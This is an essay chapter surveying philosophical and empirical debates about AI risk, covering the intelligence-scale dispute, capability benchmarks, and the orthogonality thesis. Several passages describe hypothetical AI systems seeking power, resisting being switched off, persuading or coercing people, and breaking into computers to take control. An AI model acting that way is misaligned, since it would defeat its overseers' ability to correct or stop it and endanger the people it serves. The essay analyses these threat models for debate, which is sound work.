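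Alexander wrote that he did want to "rule the universe", but explained that he meant rule by humans, or by something that respects humans, rather than by himself. He accepted that a central power that can see everything risks becoming another Stalin, and that a world without a central power stays caught in destructive competition. Yudkowsky has proposed something similar but less grand. He thinks survival requires somebody to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building lethal AI. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run AI.

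Carlsmith examined these passages in 2024, in a series of essays called "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". He shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook and credits Yudkowsky with first making him worry about AI. But he is troubled by a pattern he sees in that outlook, in which someone who trusts neither nature nor intelligence to produce anything good will want to control as much of the world as possible. Carlsmith calls this impulse yang, after the active principle in Chinese thought, and contrasts it with yin, which is closer to letting things be.

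In its simplest form, Carlsmith says, this outlook reduces an agent to a set of values and an amount of power to act on them. History then becomes a competition for power between agents with different values. On this view, every sufficiently intelligent agent wants resources by default, including the humans trying to stop an AI from taking them all. Carlsmith warns that if you condemn the AI as greedy, "you can end up lobbing insults at the AI that apply to yourself". Yudkowsky, for example, has spoken of wanting to "eat the galaxies", by which he means filling them with conscious beings who look about with wonder.

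The standard reply to Pinker therefore doesn't answer Gillis. The reply is that an agent can seek power without any lust for it, simply because power is useful. This answers the charge that risk thinkers attribute human urges to machines. But the same reasoning applies to a government, a company or a movement that sets out to make AI safe. Even if its members sincerely want only to protect people, they would still have reasons to gather resources, weaken their rivals and resist anyone who tried to stop them.

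Carlsmith notes that people have learned to distrust humans who say their power is acceptable because their values are good, and someone could defend the Gardener in the same way. Many people enjoy power for its own sake, and many who sought it for good purposes have rationalised terrible things. Partly for this reason, societies have developed checks and balances, individual rights and a preference for many centres of power. Carlsmith thinks these lessons are harder to see when people picture the future as a contest between agents with fixed goals. Bengio drew a similar lesson during the Facebook debate, when he suggested that no person, company or AI should have too much power.

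Carlsmith also doubts that most intelligent agents would behave like the ones in the story. An agent gains less from power if it values each extra unit of resources less than the last, or if it cares only about a limited period. Someone who would accept power if it came legitimately, without effort or wrongdoing, is very different from someone trying to become a dictator. He considers the idea that AI systems will converge strongly on dangerous kinds of power-seeking "one of the weaker bits of the AI risk story", though he still thinks the risk is disturbingly high. If the idea is false, the danger is smaller and the case for a Gardener is weaker.

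The hardest case for Gillis is what Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, where some technology will destroy civilisation unless people give up their present loose and partly lawless order. Keeping power divided would not be safe in such a world. Gillis would have to show that we don't live in one, or that people could stop a dangerous AI without creating an authority powerful enough to become dangerous itself.

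## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep growing? The dispute from 2016

A machine that wanted power would be much less frightening if it could never become far more capable than people. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, doubted that anyone had a clear idea of what a far more capable machine would have more of. In a 2016 talk in Zagreb, posted on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, he set out six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needed. They are that minds exist, that they run on ordinary physics, that many kinds of mind are possible, that computers can still get much faster, that an artificial mind would work at computer speed, and that it would want to improve itself.

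Despite his mocking tone, Cegłowski agreed that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Someone who had seen only cheetahs might think nothing could go faster, but motorcycles do. He complained that people use "general intelligence" variously to mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding of people, fluency in language or accurate prediction. Without a definition, he said, we can't tell whether anyone could maximise it. He suggested that it might involve a trade-off, so that any mind much cleverer than ours would be crippled by despair.

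He also doubted that a machine could improve itself without limit. He can't find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it to become a better surgeon, and a trained network has no obvious place for such an operation. A machine could instead help design and train a successor, as human engineers do, but that wouldn't guarantee runaway growth. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's score on some test by 10 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the next gains are 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each adds slightly more than the one before, the score climbs faster and faster until something else stops it.

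### Squirrels, ships and the single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who helped found Wired magazine, made a fuller case against a single scale. Kelly (2017) asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla. He argued that nobody can, because each animal combines many kinds of thinking. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but is less intelligent in other ways. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AI will produce a great variety of alien minds instead of one mind above ours.

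Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage and colleagues answered this kind of argument with a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), which offers seven proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "larger" has no clear meaning, since one person can be taller than another but weigh less. This proof fails because a container ship exceeds a person in height, weight and volume, so we can tell which is larger without choosing a single measure of size.

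The same is true of the formula behind Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. It multiplies an agent's expected score in each environment by a weight for that environment and adds up the results. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, A scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. If the second environment counts four times as much as the first, B scores higher, 0.58 to 0.42. Kelly is right that such a ranking depends on what we decide to count. But an agent that scored 0.95 in both environments would beat A and B under any weights.

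*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who believe intelligence is one universal capacity, from pluralists, who believe it is many incomparable capacities. Pluralists often cite the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest. Realists answer that ants and humans solve the same problem in different ways, and pluralists deny that it is the same problem. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that if pluralists count every way of thinking that suits its surroundings as intelligent, the word applies to every surviving species and no longer distinguishes anything.

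The risk argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". It requires only a machine that outperforms people at the things that matter in a conflict. Kelly's objection to this version was that no single machine would ever do everything better than we do, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a general-purpose device performs worse than specialised ones. This prediction about technology is a more useful objection than the one about meaning. But trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed. A modern phone takes better photographs than an early digital camera and is also a map, a radio and a calculator.

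Kelly also argued that intelligence must have a limit, because nothing physical is infinite, and that for all we know we are close to it. He was surely right that a limit exists, but he had no more evidence than Rao that it lies near the human level. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found Kelly's case unconvincing and called it almost certain that machines will surpass us eventually, though not soon.

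### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. He argued that intelligence is always ability at particular problems in a particular environment. In support, he cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no problem-solving method beats any other on average over all possible problems. He also argued that a human brain gets most of its power from its surroundings, such as language, books, tools and other people, so a cleverer brain by itself wouldn't achieve much more.

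Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in all possible worlds. Suppose someone sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. Across all eight possible strings of three digits, every rule for guessing is right exactly four times. If the world produces only 000 and 111, the rule "repeat the last digit" is right every time. Our world is very regular, so one method can do well at a very wide range of the problems that arise in it. This answers the point about the theorems but not Chollet's point about tools and other people, although a machine can use the same books and tools, and work with many copies of itself.

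In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed a way to measure intelligence instead of arguing about its limits. He objected to judging a system by its skill at a task, because developers can raise that skill by adding training data. If one program needs 50 matches to reach a certain standard at a new game and another needs five million, they end up equally skilled, but the first learns more efficiently. Chollet defined intelligence as this efficiency in learning new skills, taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were.

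He made a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One such rule is "fill in every enclosed shape". The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing many facts gives little advantage.

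Chollet partly agrees with each side. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible quote his essay, but Oldenburg and colleagues list his ARC test among those that realists use, because it scores very different systems on one scale. His two positions are compatible, since learning ability could vary in degree and be measurable, and an enormous amount of it could still run into limits set by the environment.

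### Einstein, a thousand times faster

In 2022 Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange with Pinker, on his blog. The model they had in mind was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Pinker claimed that general intelligence is a meaningless idea when applied to machines. He proposed defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and expected "just better and better gadgets".

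His definition is very close to Legg and Hutter's, but they add up an agent's performance across environments, and he sees no reason to. He wrote that nobody should care whether the best car driver would also be a good babysitter.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence. Instead, he described a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. It would do a year of thinking in just under nine hours, so if it started with the physics of 1904, it would reach special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added fast versions of other scientists and artists, and thousands of copies of each. He thought these programs would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, and that most people would be willing to call them superintelligent. If brains work by computation, nothing in principle rules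 out such programs.

Pinker had three replies. First, he said that Einstein was not a genius in many fields, and gave Einstein's proposal of a world government to secure peace as an example. Second, he argued that speed does little for a search in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, searching a thousand times faster lets a scientist consider theories only about ten bits more complex, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Third, he said that science needs experiments, which faster thinking does not speed up.

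Aaronson thought, correctly, that the second reply changed the subject. The program is a sped-up copy of Einstein, so it already has his talent for finding short cuts through the possibilities. Pinker's point about experiments is much stronger. Suppose a project takes 100 months, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for results. Thinking a thousand times faster reduces the total to about 10.1 months, which makes the project only about ten times faster. A fast mind would therefore gain enormously in mathematics and software, where it can check most ideas on a computer, and much less in medicine.

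The writer Sarah Constantin then asked Pinker why the general factor of human intelligence, which he had long defended, shouldn't still make sense beyond the human range. This factor, known as *g*, accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across different mental tests. Pinker replied, as Aaronson reports in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that *g* is like a pentathlete's total score. Better swimmers may tend to be better fencers too, but the total doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody designs a machine by imagining a super-athlete. He added that ordinary programs could beat people at some parts of an IQ test by the 1970s, but this brought nobody closer to curing cancer.

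Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We could recognise flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength if we saw them together, but no single physiology produces them all. Aaronson answered with an imaginary 19th-century sceptic who asks why anyone would expect a single device to play music, hold books, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. The sceptic would have given engineers sensible advice about how hard each job was, but would have been wrong to think the device made no sense.

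By this stage Pinker had retreated a little, from saying that the idea is meaningless to saying that nothing in the world will ever correspond to it. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) shows why his first complaint still appealed to people who study how minds work. The post expresses distrust of definitions that name no mechanism, though it accepts that superior minds are conceivable. It describes future humans as far beyond us as a modern engineer would be beyond the people at King Arthur's court. The engineer's advantage would come from knowledge his society had built up over centuries, not from a better brain.

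Pinker discussed the subject again in 2023, in letters to the commentator Richard Hanania. Hanania had suggested that arguments about *g* lead people to imagine intelligence as a single scale that covers all animals and machines. Pinker agreed that people treat it as a magic ingredient. He thinks of it as a gadget that computes useful results in a particular kind of world and can't provide knowledge of what it has had no chance to observe. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who fear AI of starting from a few assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. Long arguments deserve that suspicion, which is why Carlsmith gave each of his premises a probability. But if having to run experiments slows a machine down, the danger arrives later or in fewer fields, and showing that it never arrives would take a further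 argument.

### Deutsch on minds that can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, reached an optimistic conclusion from almost the opposite starting point. He believes that general intelligence is real and that people already have all of it. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation recorded by Walker, he starts from the fact that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation any physical object can. He concludes that some program must match a human mind, and that no machine could ever be more than an artificial general intelligence, because no program could go beyond what a universal computer can do.

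In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch similarly claims that a mind that can create explanations can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but people can add to their own speed and memory with computers. On this view, no mind can exceed ours in what it is able to understand the way ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.

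The argument's weak point is the phrase "in principle", which leaves out speed. With enough memory, a Z80 chip from the 1970s could run any program that exists. But a computer a billion times slower than a modern one would need 2.7 million years to do what the modern one does in a day. Two minds might be able to understand the same things, and the slower one could still have no chance in a conflict, where it matters who understands first. People could close the gap with computers of their own only if they could use them as well as the machine does.

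Deutsch also argues that a creative machine can't be an obedient one, because nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. An inventor in 1900 who wanted abundant electricity would hardly have thought to study the uranium atom. A machine barred from certain lines of thought would therefore get stuck sooner or later. He considers creative machines people, who would have rights and would become moral in the way other people do, and he thinks the most likely AI disaster is a slave revolt. Pinker objected that a machine could need complete freedom in what it thinks about without needing any freedom in what it wants.

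Pinker and Deutsch also disagreed about whether anyone would build a general machine. Pinker saw no more use for one than for a vehicle that flies the Atlantic and performs brain surgery. Deutsch answered that washing machines once had specially made electronics but now contain universal computers, because a mass-produced general chip with the right program is cheaper. Language models have followed the same course, and companies now use one model to translate, summarise, write code and answer questions, jobs that each used to need a separate system.

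### A common factor in language models

Since about 2023, researchers have had enough models and tests to ask whether machines have something like *g*. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across test-takers, called the first component, and calculates its share of the total variation. If every pair of the *n* tests has correlation *r*, that share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

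| Correlation between each pair of three tests | Calculation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 | 80% |
| 0.2 | (1 + 2 × 0.2)/3 | 47% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 33% |

A share of 47% is less impressive than it sounds, because even three unrelated tests would give 33%. With a share of 80%, a model's result on one test predicts its results on the others well.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to dozens of openly available models and their results on standard tests, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second and third mostly separated models that were relatively strong at reasoning or at programming. Someone who believes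 in general ability would predict roughly this result, and Kelly would not. Scott Alexander used such evidence in 2026.

The research institute Epoch AI gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that each system has one level of capability and each test has one level of difficulty, and that the expected score depends on the gap between them. A system whose capability equals a test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, which rises towards 100% for more capable systems. By fitting all the results at once, Epoch can compare systems that never took the same tests. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship at 167. The units are arbitrary, so the difference doesn't mean that the newer model is a third more intelligent. Because the index is built on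 the assumption of a single scale, it is evidence for one only to the extent that it predicts individual scores well.

A common factor needn't come from a common mechanism. Among children aged 3 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. The computing power used to train models could likewise raise their scores on different tests. If scores on two tests each had a correlation of 0.84 with computing power and nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.84², or about 0.7, which is enough to produce the 80% in the table. Ruan and colleagues did find that, within a family of models, the main component rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Similar training data would also make scores correlate, as would companies working on all the popular tests at once.

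This supports Pinker's view that the factor is more like horsepower than like a part of the engine. It gives less support to his position on risk, because a company that can raise dozens of abilities together by spending more on computers and data doesn't need to find a single faculty behind them. Still, the factor describes only existing systems and the abilities that have been tested, and few of the tests involve running an organisation for years or repairing a machine by hand. The factor also doesn't show how far those abilities can grow, just as a strong common factor among athletes wouldn't show that one of them will someday run 100 metres in five seconds. Nor does it show that the most capable system will gain power over others.

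### Predictions and results

Pinker wrote in June 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and people were soon using it for all of these. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Pinker was wrong about the uses, but he had some reason to worry about the blunders. He also doubted that larger models would stop making the mistakes his colleagues had found in GPT-3. Later models avoid most of them, though developers gave these models a great deal of further training as well as making them larger.

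His claims about cars have held up better. He wrote that machines were years if not decades from driving better than people, and that progress came from engineering aimed at that one problem. By 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, and the company's studies reported that they had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. But the cars kept to areas the company had mapped, and Waymo had spent more than 15 years working specifically on driving.

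Aaronson also reported a failure of his own. According to New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he used to think the idea that human-level AI would simply arrive once computers were fast enough was one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He had expected centuries of research into how to use that speed. In 2022 he named original mathematical proofs as something to watch for by 2030, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs of gold-medal standard for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

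In 2017, Kelly found that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, but he found no evidence that its performance was. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, measured performance in an ordinary unit, the time a software task takes a skilled person. It found that the length of task a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is exponential growth in something people care about. Kelly could fairly answer that the resources grew exponentially too, and that a task twice as long needn't take twice the intelligence.

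Chollet's tests are the best evidence on learning, since he designed them to resist memorisation. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 76% at the end of 2024, and by 2026 the best models were at about 98%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet helped set up, then made the task harder. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out both the aim and the rules. Humans can solve all of them. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

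In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes information between game and model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. By Chollet's own definition, a high score proves less if developers have trained on many similar games, and outsiders can't tell how much companies have done this. But the results do show that it was wrong to conclude from the early scores that these methods could never learn an unfamiliar task.

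### From "smarter" to "in control"

Mike Brock thinks risk advocates would still need another argument even if the critics gave up all these points and accepted that machines will be smarter than people in every way that matters. In a 2026 essay for his newsletter, Notes from the Circus, he complains about podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine themselves as an animal at the mercy of humans. He traces the comparison to a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that our intelligence gives us power over other animals, so the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. Brock asks which properties of the animal, or of its masters, the software is supposed to have. He objects that people go from software being better at a task to its being smarter in general, and then to its pursuing a future of its own, without defending either step.

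Cegłowski had made the same complaint with jokes. He said Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and an AI on a server would likewise have to persuade people to do things for it. He also cited Australia's failed campaign against emus in 1932, which used soldiers with machine guns.

Both examples are less reassuring than they look. People, unlike cats, can follow an argument, and language models learn from an immense record of what people say to one another. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that when the model had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. The soldiers sent against the emus went home, but the government later paid farmers a bounty, which they claimed on more than 57,000 birds in six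 months of 1934. The species survived mainly because nobody was trying to exterminate it.

The best answer to Brock is to name the abilities that matter. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, but humans prevailed because they make weapons, cooperate in thousands and pass on what they learn. None of this requires intelligence to be a single quantity. Software could have all of these advantages. It can write programs that break into other computers, run as many copies of itself as there are machines for, and share what one copy learns with the others at once. The break-in at Hugging Face showed a limited form of the first two. People can test this version of the claim one ability at a time, and Brock accepts that a demonstrated dangerous capability would be worth hearing about.

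He also accepts that instrumental convergence deserves an answer, but points out that the argument assumes a system that already pursues a goal. It doesn't show that any particular model keeps the same objective as circumstances change, or that the model could defeat every attempt to constrain it. He is right, and no amount of evidence about a general factor would show either of these things.

The comparison also leaves out that AI systems depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair the buildings that house them, whereas humans never depended on gorillas. A machine that turned against people today would soon stop working. This protection lasts only as long as people do those jobs, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate them.

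## Does understanding bring better values? Philosophers' objections from 2016

Several philosophers think that a machine capable enough to manage without human help would also understand better than we do what is worth pursuing, and would drop a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Bostrom and Armstrong had argued that a machine's capability and goals can vary independently. Their critics answer that the two are connected, though they disagree about how.

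### Working out what a goal means

The philosopher Steve Petersen started from a point that Bostrom accepts, which is that nobody can write down a complicated goal in full. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows that even "maximise paperclips" leaves a lot open. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, or one that would snap at the first use? If a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips would defeat its own purpose. So the machine has to learn the details of its goal, and Petersen thinks this learning could make it ethical:

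1. A superintelligence with a complex final goal must learn what that goal is.
2. It can do this only by seeking coherence, which means fitting its aims and beliefs together so that they support one another.
3. A coherent plan has to respect the aims of the machine's future selves. Because software is so easy to copy and alter, no sharp line separates those selves from other agents whose aims are connected with its own.
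4. The machine's designers are among these connected agents, and their aims are connected with everyone else's.
5. Making a coherent whole out of everyone's aims is more or less what ethical reasoning is.
6. So the machine would probably be ethical.

In the second step, Petersen answers a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason must depend on another goal, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn better final goals. Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, and we think he is better for it. We could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that most of the task of pursuing it is deciding what it consists of. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between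 finding the means to a vague end and working out what that end is, and that coherence can guide both.

Petersen admits that coherence alone may not be enough, since a Caligula could coherently aim to maximise suffering, so he needs the third step. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman called Hortense, who has the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit described. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that she will want to cancel on the day, so she plans to have thugs drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with a strange preference. To carry out its plans, a machine has to cooperate with its later selves, and Petersen thinks it will see its designers as earlier links in the same chain. It will therefore consider why they wanted paperclips. If the designer was a mad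 scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, the machine will look beyond her to the people whose aims are connected with hers.

The fourth step is the hardest to accept, because you can know why somebody made you without caring about it. A child may fully understand why her parents wanted a doctor in the family and still become a musician.

Uncertainty about a goal doesn't guarantee caution either. In the method that Petersen takes from Bostrom, the machine gives each candidate goal a probability and chooses the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose it is 98% sure that only useful paperclips count and 2% sure that all paperclips do. Turning the whole planet into paperclips scores 0 on the first goal and 1,000 on the second, while running an ordinary factory scores 10 on both. Conversion averages 20, twice as much as the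 factory. If the first goal instead scores conversion at −1,000, because it kills the customers, the average falls to −960 and the machine chooses the factory. Coherence doesn't determine whether that score should be 0 or −1,000.

Petersen also has in mind a machine that reasons about what it should want. A trained network gets its first goals from training, not from such reasoning. The game-playing agent, for example, came to value keys without considering whether they were worth having. A more capable network might later reflect on its goals, but it would judge any alternatives by the goals it already had.

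Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't cover simple goals. If somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that were enough to start a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven, make an objection about logic. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for AI risk to two premises and a conclusion:

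1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first needs general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, the means-end skill in Bostrom's definition. If so, the argument fails in the same way as "feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark".

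Müller and Cannon then ask whether either meaning of "intelligence" could work in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise seems to fail. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why. A mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same.

The first premise seems to fail if intelligence is only instrumental. A chess program deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its need for electricity or the option of winning by attacking its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. A machine that threatened humanity would have to think like the general, and they see no reason why such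 a mind would never question its own goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superhuman Go program. They say people who worry about AI assume the program could think that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet these people seem to assume it couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

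The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) distinguishes two ways a thought can be accessible to a machine. In the weak sense, the machine can consider whether the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything people can, so every thought on the list is accessible to it in this sense. In the strong sense, the machine can also conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense, because a clever mind won't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing all humans leads to fewer wins at Go, the machine will reject the claim because, other things being equal, it is false.

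Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. He leaves open how often it would, which he thinks may depend on its design. But he argues that it would rarely change the goal as a result, because it could only judge a new goal by its current one, as with Gandhi and the pill.

The exceptions he describes involve other agents, as in his earlier paper with Miller and Yampolskiy. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy a paperclip maximiser, along with every paperclip the more powerful AI can find, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will result in more paperclips, so it adopts the new goal.

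The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not to maximise paperclips. He later conceded that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

Häggström is right about the logic. A machine could rethink everything it does to reach its goal without ever giving up the goal, just as a general may be willing to abandon any battle for the sake of the war but not the war itself. Such rethinking is enough for the first premise, and the second requires only that the machine could keep its goal. Both premises can therefore use the same notion of intelligence, an ability to achieve goals in every area that matters in a conflict. That ability would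 include understanding ethics well enough to predict how people who care about it will behave.

He is less convincing when he claims that all intelligence is instrumental because every part of it could serve some goal. An ability that serves a goal can also undermine it, as when someone studies history to win political arguments and ends up changing sides. His point about standards also works best for a machine with one clear final goal. He attributes changes in our goals partly to confusion about what we want, but a trained machine might be confused in the same way. If its goals conflicted and it had no ranking of them, reflection could change how much weight it gave each, much as Petersen expects.

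Müller and Cannon consider two ways to defend the risk argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. They object that anyone who holds this view can no longer discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism yet argues about ethics almost every day. The second defence is that a machine might recognise what is right without being motivated to do it.

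Their conclusion is also less comforting than it sounds, because they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. The kind of intelligence it had would make little difference to the people it harmed.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. Some of them think this gives a direct argument against the orthogonality thesis:

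1. Some things are worth pursuing and others aren't, whatever anyone wants.
2. A mind that reasons far better than we do would find out which.
3. A fully rational mind that knows something is worth pursuing will pursue it.
4. So a superintelligence would not devote itself to paperclips.

One blogger who defends this argument supports its second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. The blogger argues that a machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, although nobody can see or touch a number. If it can discover abstract truths like these, it should be able to discover moral ones. The blogger adds that we can imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, but we wouldn't expect such a person to exist.

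The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a machine that gets its calculus wrong will build bridges that fall down, but it may succeed at everything it tries while being wrong about the badness of suffering. A reader of the blog added that false moral views can be perfectly consistent. He pictured beliefs as a web with many centres, each a coherent set of views. Reasoning leads a mind from its starting point towards one of these centres, but nothing shows which one is true. Moral realism could then be correct, and minds that started far apart would still never agree.

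The blogger replied that reasoning can also show us new truths directly, so that someone who once saw nothing irrational in ignoring pain on future Tuesdays can come to see that it is irrational. People do have such experiences, but they all have human brains and know what pain is like, so their experiences tell us little about what a machine would see.

The blogger also puts the chance that moral realism is true at 85%, then raises it to 92.5% by wagering that we can ignore the case where nothing matters. The young Yudkowsky made a similar bet in 1997. The wager might give people a reason to act as though realism were true, but it doesn't make realism more likely, and it wouldn't make a machine kinder.

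In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a 2023 blog post, Aaronson makes a more modest claim, based on human history instead of moral theory. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 could care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from goals to that degree. He therefore rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis and believes at most in what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

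His main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He credits it with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also describes the Second World War as an enormous test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful scientists.

The war is a poor test because the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union and had far more people and factories. Germany did lose many of its best physicists by persecuting Jews, which suggests that cruelty is a disadvantage for anyone who needs to recruit talented people. A machine that could copy itself wouldn't have that need. Some able people also stayed in Germany, including Wernher von Braun, an SS officer who developed the V-2 missile, which concentration camp prisoners were forced to build. He later led the design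 of the rocket that took Americans to the moon.

The evidence from education is better, but nearly everyone who is educated already has some sympathy for others. Learning what slaves suffered turns people against slavery if they mind suffering, but a torturer could use the same knowledge. So Aaronson has good evidence about creatures like us. Experiments are needed to tell whether a network trained on our writing is enough like us, and researchers have been running them on language models since 2023. Aaronson doubts that such systems will pursue a single goal obsessively, since even ChatGPT's goal depends on how one describes it.

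David Deutsch believes that people improve their moral ideas in the same way as their scientific ones, by proposing them, criticising them and discarding the mistakes, so moral and intellectual progress might go together. His followers infer that a machine that is brilliant at finding errors in physics must also be able to look for errors in its own aims, because both depend on the same willingness to criticise.

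Countries that allowed open criticism have tended to improve in both respects. But much of the moral criticism came from the people who were suffering, such as former slaves and women without the vote, who often had to argue against well-educated men who had seen no error. A machine with nothing to gain from listening to us might never hear such criticism, or might use it only to predict our behaviour. Häggström's question about standards also applies here. A theory in physics fails when an experiment contradicts it, but Deutsch's followers would have to say what counts as failure for the aim of making paperclips.

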